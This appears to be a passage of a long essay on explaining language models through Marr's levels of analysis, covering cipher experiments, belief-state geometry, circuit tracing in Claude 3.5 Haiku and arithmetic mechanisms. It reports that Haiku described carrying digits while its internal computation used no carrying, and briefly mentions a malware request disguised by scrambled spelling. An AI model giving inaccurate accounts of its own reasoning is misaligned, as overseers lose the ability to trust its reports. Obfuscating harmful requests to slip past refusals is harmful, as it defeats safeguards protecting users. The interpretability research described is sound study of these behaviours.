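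McCracken and colleagues took a more mixed approach. They began with the problem, guessing that networks would use the exact Chinese remainder theorem whenever p had suitable factors. Early results seemed to support this. But they then noticed that the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, alongside others that didn't, and that the units for both kinds behaved alike, so they revised the theory. They had started where Marr recommended, with the problem, but they would have kept the wrong theory if they hadn't examined the weights.

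The researchers had set the problem themselves, so none of this work tested whether examining a network's parts can reveal an unknown problem. A fairer test would replace the numbers with meaningless symbols and give an investigator the trained network without saying what it does. If the network had clean circles, a good investigator could probably find them, put the symbols in order and realise that the task was a kind of addition. She could also identify the task without looking inside the network, by writing out all 12,769 answers and studying the pattern.

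## Explaining language models from the task they were trained on

Nobody has to guess what task a language model learned, because its developers wrote the task down. Training reduces the penalty of −log₂ p for each word, added up over whole documents. If a document consists of tokens (words or fragments of words) x₁ to x_T, the total is

L = −Σ log₂ P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}), with the sum running over t from 1 to T.

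The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Its average training loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. If "letter" follows "I wrote a" 30% of the time, the best probability for the model to give it is 30%.

As in Marr's chess example, the goal alone hardly describes the problem. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) described it more fully using an idea from the psychologist John Anderson, who described a problem by the system's goal, its environment and the limits on what it can compute. A language model's goal is to predict the next word, its environment is Internet text, and its limits are those of a transformer. Most of the paper's predictions depend on the environment, since Internet text determines which words and tasks are common.

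### Later stages of training

Prediction is now only the first stage of training. Developers usually go on to train the model on human preferences. People compare replies, a second network learns to score replies as those people would, and the model learns to produce replies with high scores. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original model, and the ideal result is then

P_new(y|x) ∝ P_old(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

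where x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The old probabilities remain as a factor. If one reply was a thousand times as likely as another before this stage, the other needs a score about 6.9β higher to catch up.

Training on problems with checkable answers changes the goal more. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the usual objective as maximising the average reward, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose the evidence in a question gives A a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. A model trained to predict should assign them those probabilities. If it then picks its answers at random with those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always answering A would earn a higher average reward, because A is right 60% of the time. The paper notes that this kind of training encourages models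 to guess when they are uncertain, and discusses a variant that also rewards them for stating their confidence accurately.

This later training may still leave intact most of what the model learned from prediction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The overall distribution of outputs stayed much the same, and the main changes were at a few critical tokens, such as "But" or "Wait" where the reasoning changes direction. On the other hand, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a task on which prediction followed by reinforcement learning beat prediction alone. The model had to say whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, and some of the training examples worked through the answer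 step by step.

So "predict the next token" no longer describes the whole problem, though it still describes a large part of it. McCoy and colleagues left the later stages of training out of their first analysis because prediction took up most of it.

### Predicting mistakes from the task

McCoy and colleagues wanted to predict mistakes on tasks that have one right answer, where it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode a message, the model has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

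P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. But if it has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor will be above zero for some wrong answers, and a common wrong answer may then score higher than the right one.

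For example, one coded sentence said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the code a probability of 0.9 if the word is "chanted" and only 0.02 if it is "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying these makes "changed" the more probable answer, by 2 to 0.9. The researchers had made many such sentences by replacing one word in an ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely word, and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was correct.

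For the main experiments, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They replaced some of the words to get less likely sentences ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled those to get very unlikely ones ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They also compared common tasks with rare ones that are no harder. GPT-4's results included these:

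| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 (ordinary or shuffled sentence) | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order (ordinary or shuffled) | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin (ordinary or shuffled) | 83% | 28% |
| Sort words (alphabetical or reverse order) | 80% | 32% |
| Multiply and add (Celsius to Fahrenheit, or a similar made-up formula) | 33% | 0% |

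Sorting numbers served as a control. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well at both (82% and 80%). The effect appeared even in counting. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list had 30 letters but only 17% when it had 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

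GPT-4 decoded messages far more accurately when the shift was one of those common online, which are 13 (used on puzzle forums to hide hints), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 1. It decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. On rare shifts it sometimes gave a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy, instead of the real message. Bayes' rule predicts this for a model that can get almost no information from the code and has to rely on which messages are common.

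It would be hard to guess from human performance that a shift of 2 is much harder than a shift of 3 for a language model. This is a success for starting with the problem, and McCoy and colleagues needed no access to the weights. They later repeated the work with five models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). They found the predicted effects in most cases, although some models scored too low on the ciphers to show any.

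The account doesn't explain everything. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. With a shift of 2, it also produced sentences about decryption and code breakers when the real message was about something else. Such sentences are uncommon, so the words probably came from the instructions.

McCoy and colleagues also concede that objectives other than next-word prediction would have these effects. Any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences, and any system that learns from examples would probably do better on common tasks. So their results are evidence for a broad family of problem statements that includes next-word prediction.

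*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct way to measure a model's expectations. It gives small models random letters and asks which shift produced them. Random letters fit every shift equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

### Reasoning models on the ciphers

GPT-4's scores are now out of date. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it many of the tests GPT-4 had taken. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It also tended to write more tokens of reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

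The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared in o1-preview. It was almost perfect at joining either the first or the second letters of a list of words, while GPT-4 could hardly join the second letters at all. But a gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

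McCoy and colleagues say these results support their approach, because training for reasoning should improve performance and training for prediction should leave traces. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. They could have credited the reasoning training if the gaps had disappeared, or blamed prediction if nothing had improved. They would have a better test if they could say in advance how large the remaining gap should be.

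Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared real words with nonsense. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded all of the phrases made of real words but only 28% of the nonsense. A preference for likely answers could explain this, but so could memory, since the training data may have included common words in encoded form. Encoding helps separate the two explanations, because the correct output is jumbled letters either way. GPT-4o encoded 64% of the real phrases and 4% of the nonsense, so memory probably played a part.

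They also tried two reasoning models. QwQ-32B often decoded nonsense, wrote that the result might be wrong because it wasn't English, and ran out of space before settling on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote similar doubts about the one nonsense phrase they gave it, but decoded it correctly. The expectation of ordinary English is visible in the models' reasoning. When they asked R1 to encode the same phrase, it failed all five times.

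More recent results are much better. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on single coded words with all 25 shifts, using 25 words for each. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 98.4% right, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. o3-mini therefore made about ten mistakes in 625 words. Even if all ten were on the 22 rare shifts, it got about 98% of those right. GPT-4 had scored below 3% on every rare shift, though it was tested on whole sentences, which are harder. The gap between common and rare shifts has therefore almost closed for o3-mini. But all the words were common, so the test doesn't show whether unlikely answers are still harder.

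Language models still did poorly on some harder ciphers in 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) found that no model did well on all of its ciphers and that names were a frequent source of errors on two of them. People's names are difficult to guess from context, so a model that relies on what is likely should be less accurate on them.

A model that can run code can avoid all of these mistakes. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a program for the cipher, every program worked, including on nonsense text. McCoy and colleagues had suggested code as a remedy. Their theory describes what is hard for a model that has to produce the answer token by token. Producing answers this way is a smaller part of what models do now than it was in 2023.

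### Tracking a hidden source

McCoy and colleagues used the training task to predict a model's answers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead predicted the pattern of a network's activations from the task. They started from a mathematical theory of what an ideal predictor must track.

A hypothetical machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Its three states are A (about to print 0), B (about to print 1) and C (about to print a random digit). An observer knows how the machine works but not which state it is in. At first, the observer assigns each state a probability of one third.

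Suppose the machine prints a 1. It can't have been in A. State B always prints 1 and C prints it half the time, so B was twice as likely as C. A machine that was in B is now in C, and one that was in C is now in A. The observer should therefore believe that the machine is in C with probability 2/3 and in A with probability 1/3. If the machine goes on to print 0 and then 1, the beliefs change like this:

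| Digits seen | A | B | C | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The general rule for any machine of this kind, called a hidden Markov model, is

new belief in state j = Σ_i (old belief in i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where x is the symbol that appeared, P(x, j | i) is the chance that a machine in state i prints x and moves to j, and P(x) is the overall chance of x given the old beliefs.

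After either "1, 0" or "1, 0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 in the case of "1, 0, 1", and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the case of "1, 0". A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit just as well, but would do worse on the one after. So even someone who only ever has to predict the next digit should keep track of the full beliefs.

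We can draw three probabilities that add up to 1 as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The machine above produces only seven points. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on another three-state machine, for which the beliefs about its state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They looked for weighted sums of the network's 64 final activations that reproduced the correct beliefs, and found a flat slice through the activations that showed the same fractal.

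The mapping was linear, so it couldn't perform the network's computation itself, as a flexible mapping can. The fractal also appeared only gradually during training. A mapping fitted to 20% of the data worked on the other 80%, and when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

But on this machine, different beliefs also give different predictions for the next symbol. A network that predicts well has to encode those predictions in its final layer, so the fractal there is less surprising than it looks. A second machine, which prints two random digits and then their XOR, was a better test because many of its 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, while the distances between next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%.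 The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

It is impressive that the network stored these distinctions, because it didn't obviously have to. A network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps only a summary must store the beliefs in that summary, but a transformer can look back at the earlier symbols. The linear arrangement wasn't inevitable either, since a transformer built by hand solves the XOR task perfectly without it.

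Shai and colleagues read the beliefs out of the network but didn't change them to see whether its predictions would change too. They say they don't yet know whether the network has a circuit for updating beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) then traced the geometry to a form of belief updating that a transformer can carry out with attention.

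This is hard to scale up to real language because nobody can write down the hidden source of ordinary text. That source would also have far more states than any model has activations, so a model would have to compress its beliefs, and the theory doesn't yet specify how. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids the first problem by hiding a known variable in otherwise natural-looking text, and reports that the model tracks beliefs about it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports the same kind of geometry in large models that encounter a source only in their prompt.

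*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives without knowing the source in advance. These shapes can be misleading, because one may appear even when a single feature carries all the predictive information. The paper leaves open whether models represent beliefs about things like a word's grammatical role as such shapes.

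### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose a network trains on sequences of tosses from just two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. It then sees a new sequence with six heads and four tails.

A network that has memorised the two coins should compare how likely each is to produce this sequence. The first coin is 16 times as likely to do so, so the chance of another head is about 76%. A network that has learned to handle any coin should estimate the bias from scratch. If it treats every bias as equally likely beforehand, the chance is 7/12, or about 58%. Both answers are rational under different assumptions about which coins exist, and we can tell which assumption a network uses from its predictions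 alone.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) used this kind of comparison in three settings where networks train on a mixture of tasks. In all three, the networks behaved much like an ideal Bayesian predictor, either for the particular tasks they had seen or for the wider range those tasks came from. The paper explains which strategy appears by treating it as a sensible response to the training data, given the objective and limits on computation. For example, a network can easily memorize two coins, but when there are thousands, one general rule is easier to learn and almost as accurate.

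This is a good example of what Marr wanted, because it gives a reason for the behaviour and predicts when it will change. Explaining a real language model is harder, because here the researchers chose the tasks and could calculate the ideal answers.

Large models are less consistent. The probabilities of any two events should add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4's estimates systematically broke this rule, in much the same way as people's do. They argue that the ideal is still a useful benchmark, because departures from it show which behaviour needs another kind of explanation.

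### All three levels

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) had already applied Marr's scheme to trained networks. Ku and colleagues argue that researchers should study language models at every level, using methods from cognitive science. They start from the training objective at the computational level, as McCoy and colleagues did, and want researchers to intervene on activations at the implementation level.

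They recommend studying the algorithmic level with the methods psychologists used before anyone could look inside a working brain. One is to ask which things seem similar. When researchers asked GPT-3 to rate the similarity of pairs of musical notes, its ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave, as people's do. This suggests that the model represents pitch as a spiral, with notes an octave apart lying one above the other. Another is to look for characteristic mistakes. Models that process images easily find a shape that stands out, but they do worse among many shapes when the target differs only in its combination of features. People show the same pattern, which suggests that both people and models process many items at once and mix up their features.

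Ku and colleagues accept that the algorithmic and implementation levels blur in a network, much as Pillow argued about brains. People can still ask separately what a network does, how it does it and why.

A more serious difficulty, raised in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is that until someone interprets a trained network's activations, researchers can apply Marr's levels to it only trivially, by calling the activations its representations and the whole calculation its algorithm. Psychological methods can suggest something more specific, but a spiral recovered from similarity ratings might describe how people write about music rather than how the model stores notes. The paper argues that researchers can now study a network's representations and algorithms directly because interpretability methods have improved.

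It is also unclear which problem a language model solves. It could be the prediction objective, the later rewards or the user's request, and McCoy and colleagues' results fit several of these. Even the theory of hidden sources has this difficulty, since infinitely many machines can produce the same data. Shai and colleagues reply that the data determine one simplest description, based on what each past implies about the future, and that networks should represent beliefs about the states in that description. This answers the question for a small machine. For a language model, researchers could train copies that differ only in their objective and see which mistakes change.

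Even a perfect description of the task a model was trained on may not reveal the procedure it learned. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule, not that the model calculates them itself. In their results, Claude 3 and GPT-4, which both started from next-word prediction on large amounts of text, could both decode a shift of 13. Claude 3 also did well on some of the rare shifts that GPT-4 failed on, so it had apparently learned a more general method. No one could have worked out from the description of the task which model would learn that method, or what the method was.

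## Explaining language models from their components

Finding out what method a language model has learned requires looking inside it, which researchers at Anthropic have done for several abilities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They based their approach on biology because evolution and training are both simple processes that produce intricate results. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their research method.

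### From a prompt to a graph

One example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. Both methods give the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one Haiku uses.

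The researchers first needed parts that people could read. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. They therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the same job as the model's layers of units by means of 30 million features. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. Roughly, the training minimises

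Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (cost of the active features)

where y is the output of one of the original layers, ŷ is the transcoder's version of it, and the sum runs over the layers. The first term rewards close copying, and the second keeps most features silent. On average, only 235 of the 30 million were active for each token. To label a feature, the researchers read passages of text that activate it.

The researchers then replace the model's units with the transcoder to make a replacement model. They keep the original attention steps, which move information between tokens. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, so for each prompt they add the correction each layer needs and hold the attention at its original values. This guarantees that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as Haiku, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

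With the attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s · w_st

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin" contributes 3 to that feature. Ameisen and colleagues call the map of all such effects for one prompt an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential features. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

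In the graph for the Dallas sentence, one path led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another led from the word "capital" to "say Austin". There were also signs of a shortcut that skipped "Texas".

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on Haiku itself. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The team chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

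### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those examples, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the trouble is that the copy is imperfect. On Haiku, the transcoder had an error of 21.7%, where 0 would be a perfect copy. The team also tested a replacement for a smaller 18-layer model, without corrections. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time. Small errors accumulate because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

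The method fails on other prompts because it takes the attention as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came earlier and that Haiku repeated it, but not how Haiku found the right earlier word, which is the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits the step in which Haiku recognises 1945 as the right date. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the part of the graph covering the disguised request consisted almost entirely of correction terms, which nobody can interpret.

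The interventions are also weaker evidence than they first appear. The team holds part of the network at the altered values during an intervention, so some of the effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Haiku's output. Many interventions also have to be unnaturally strong. To make Haiku give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym, the team had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation.

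Still, Ameisen and colleagues found that, across many pairs of features, one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened to the second when they ablated the first in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected Haiku to improvise the line and look for a word that fit both the rhyme and the sense only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the words in the middle to fit. They then injected features for "rabbit"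 or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

Nobody had predicted from the training task that the model would plan rhymes, though the task suggests a reason. People who write couplets often have a rhyme in mind before they finish the line, and it affects the words leading up to it. A model that guesses the rhyme early can predict those words better. This explanation is easy to think of afterwards, and it would be more convincing if someone used it to predict where models don't plan, such as in text that people write without looking ahead.

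In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that findings about the internal workings of these models count against the view that they merely imitate people by using superficial statistics about which words follow which. For example, one feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many descriptions, languages and pictures, so it connects things that share no words. Beckmann and Queloz also think the models' understanding differs radically from ours, partly because a model may use several mechanisms in parallel for one task.

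### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can see the features much more clearly in arithmetic, because they can test each one on every sum within a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active.

Haiku computes 36 + 59 in two main parts. Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9. They activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, which in turn activates a feature for totals that end in 5. Other features respond to the approximate sizes of the numbers, roughly 36 and 60, and lead to a feature for totals near 92. The two results together give 95, because it is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

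This explains why Haiku doesn't need to carry. In the method children learn at school, the tens digit depends on whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. Haiku's rough total already covers the tens, and it only has to be accurate enough to choose between 85, 95 and 105.

The design of the units explains why the table entries are there. A unit adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. Write g(a) for the contribution of the first number and h(b) for that of the second. A unit that detected "the sum is 5" in one step would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. But

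[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

so if both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The model therefore needs a step in between, with features for particular combinations such as 6 and 9.

The results of the interventions mostly matched this account. When the team suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

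The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside sums, in academic references to the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku can work out the year from the volume number. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku changed its prediction to 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and no carrying. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. So its explanation is mimicry, because it reproduces what a person would say and has little to do with how Haiku got the answer.

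Based on examples of ordinary text, the researchers first thought the feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for totals ending in 5. They found the error because they could check every sum. They expect to do worse with features they can't check this way, such as those for subtly different ways of refusing a request.

### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four other language models by studying individual units. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, they located a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on simple sums. The circuit needed only about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the model's later layers.

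Many of these units follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are the same. For 226 − 68, several rules each add a little to the score of 158 until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to at least one rule. They counted a 60% overlap between the rule and the unit's activity as a match, which isn't a very strict standard. But when they removed all the units for one rule, accuracy fell more on the problems that rule covers than on others.

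They call this method a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a proper algorithm and a memorised list of answers. It sounds like one of Marr's Type 2 theories, which have no simpler description. Yet addition itself has about as good a Type 1 theory as any problem could have, as Marr's cash register example shows. So the only doubt is whether anyone can describe this way of adding more briefly than by listing its rules.

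Later work suggests that language models can be explained from their components, at least in part. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 units in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers, and the same units help with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Each group of these units places the total on a circle with a certain number of positions. The total 14 is at position 0 on a circle of 2 and at position 4 on circles of 5 and 10. Because 24 has the same positions on those circles, a circle of 20 is needed to distinguish the two.

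On this account, "the total is even" isn't a separate rule, because the circle of 2 already shows whether the total is even. A few circles give a much shorter description than hundreds of rules. The small networks that learned modular addition also used circles, but the language model's circles have sizes that suit ordinary decimal numbers.

The circles don't explain everything, though. Ameisen and colleagues found important features in Haiku for totals that begin with a certain digit, such as 9, and circles can't describe these features. Feucht and colleagues had to use activity ten times as strong as they had measured to change Llama's answers by moving the total around its circles, so other parts of the model probably help too.

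*Convergent Evolution* (2026) traces some of the variation to the way a model reads and writes numbers. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute remainders after division by 1,000, which leads it to use circles. If every answer is a single token, several methods work, and which representation the model learns is an accident of the training algorithm. The form of the problem therefore explains some of the untidiness, so the bag looks less like a pure Type 2 case than it did in 2024, although nobody has a complete short description of how any large model adds.

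### The right output by the wrong steps

Ameisen and colleagues say they train the transcoder to mimic the original model's activations. This is mimicry in a narrower sense than Marr's. A replacement model could match Haiku's activations at every layer but compute them by different steps, and then the graph would explain the replacement model rather than Haiku.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks researchers overlooked how much was at stake when they switched from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features. A poor one may be hard to read, but it only describes what the activations contain, while a transcoder also has to carry out a computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found transcoders at least as good as autoencoders on measures such as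 sparsity and readability, but a transcoder can do well on these and still have a false mechanism.

Olah's demonstration uses a network that removes the minus sign from each number in a list, treating each number separately. He trained a transcoder to copy the network on data in which one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appeared repeatedly. The transcoder developed a feature for that list, although the original network has no such feature. This lets the transcoder handle the list with one active feature instead of three.

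Suppose this feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result (if positive) in all three places. For (1, 1, 1) it gives 1, 1, 1, which is right. For (1, 1, 0.5) it would give 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, while the original network gives 1, 1, 0.5. You can't detect the mistake from the output for the repeated list, but you can detect it from how the output responds to a small change. Changing the second number affects only the second output in the original network, but the first three outputs in the copy. Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between the two networks' responses to small changes, and the false feature disappeared. In real models he wouldn't want a perfect match, because each unit contributes to several features, which blurs these responses.

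Another toy example concerns the design Anthropic used, the cross-layer transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* starts with a small network whose first layer checks, for each of two pairs of inputs, whether exactly one input is on. Its second layer combines the two results. The transcoder gave the right output every time, but it used only first-layer features. Its training encourages this because the penalty increases very little when an active feature also writes to later layers, and increases more when another feature activates.

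This kind of mistake hides steps rather than inventing them, so it gives little reason to doubt that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, especially since the California swap worked on Haiku itself. The apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a transcoder that merges steps could create that appearance.

Researchers can test for unfaithfulness by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but that the two models differed substantially after several more layers. Larger transcoders copied the activations better, but there were signs that the direction of these effects became slightly less faithful, so a closer copy isn't necessarily a better explanation.

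Reading circuits directly from the weights is also difficult. According to a 2026 note on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes, helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Someone who looked only at the largest connections would miss some helpful ones and include some harmful ones.

### From information to mechanism

Much of the confusion about such results arises because researchers claim more than an experiment can show. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the claims that researchers tend to conflate. Llama's way of counting months is a good case for applying these distinctions.

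Researchers had earlier found that language models arrange the months in a circle, like a clock face. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to calculate. Feucht and colleagues found no sign that the model counts forward around the circle. The circle for the answer appears only several layers after the model combines August with six. In brain research, too, the category of an object that someone sees can be read from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify it.

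An intervention can show that a model uses some information, but not what role the altered part plays. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other areas that could function without that region. Language models can compensate for damage too. To identify a part's role, researchers have to say what operation it performs and predict a particular result. Feucht and colleagues did this when they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months. They predicted that the model would answer "February", and at the right layer it did about as well as it normally does on such questions.

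Explaining a mechanism requires showing how its parts depend on each other, as well as what each part does. Haiku's addition is the better example here. Suppressing the features for the last digit left the rough total mostly intact, and suppressing the rough features left the last digit intact, so the two routes run in parallel. Hu and colleagues then ask what stays the same in other conditions. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in their 18-layer model. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that three Llama models use a common set of units whether a sum appears in symbols, a word problem or code.

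Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat their choice of parts as a guess. Nikankin and colleagues looked at single units and found a collection of rules, while Feucht and colleagues looked at patterns across units and found circles. The choice of measurement also affects the answer. But a researcher could follow all these principles without explaining why the method suits the problem. For Haiku, that explanation came from thinking about what carrying is for and what a single unit can compute.

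### Whether it helps in practice

If researchers understand a model's parts, they should be able to use that knowledge to do things they otherwise couldn't. Sparse autoencoders have a disappointing record on this test. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' messages, but got better results from a linear probe, a simple baseline that fits a weighted sum of the model's activations to labelled examples. Earlier that year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of making a model talk about a chosen concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked best, and autoencoders weren't competitive.

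A probe can only find what its makers already have examples of. Defenders of autoencoders hope to discover things nobody thought to look for, and comparing how well the two methods detect harmful messages doesn't measure that. Like an autoencoder, a probe reads the model's internal activity, so its success counts against the autoencoder's way of dividing that activity into parts, but not against studying the activity in general.

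Late in 2025 the DeepMind team went further and gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now picks practical problems, measures progress on tasks that stand in for them, and tries the simplest method first. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this pragmatic approach as one of six in the field, alongside an ambitious one that still aims for complete understanding. The survey also says it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the most serious failures that other methods miss.

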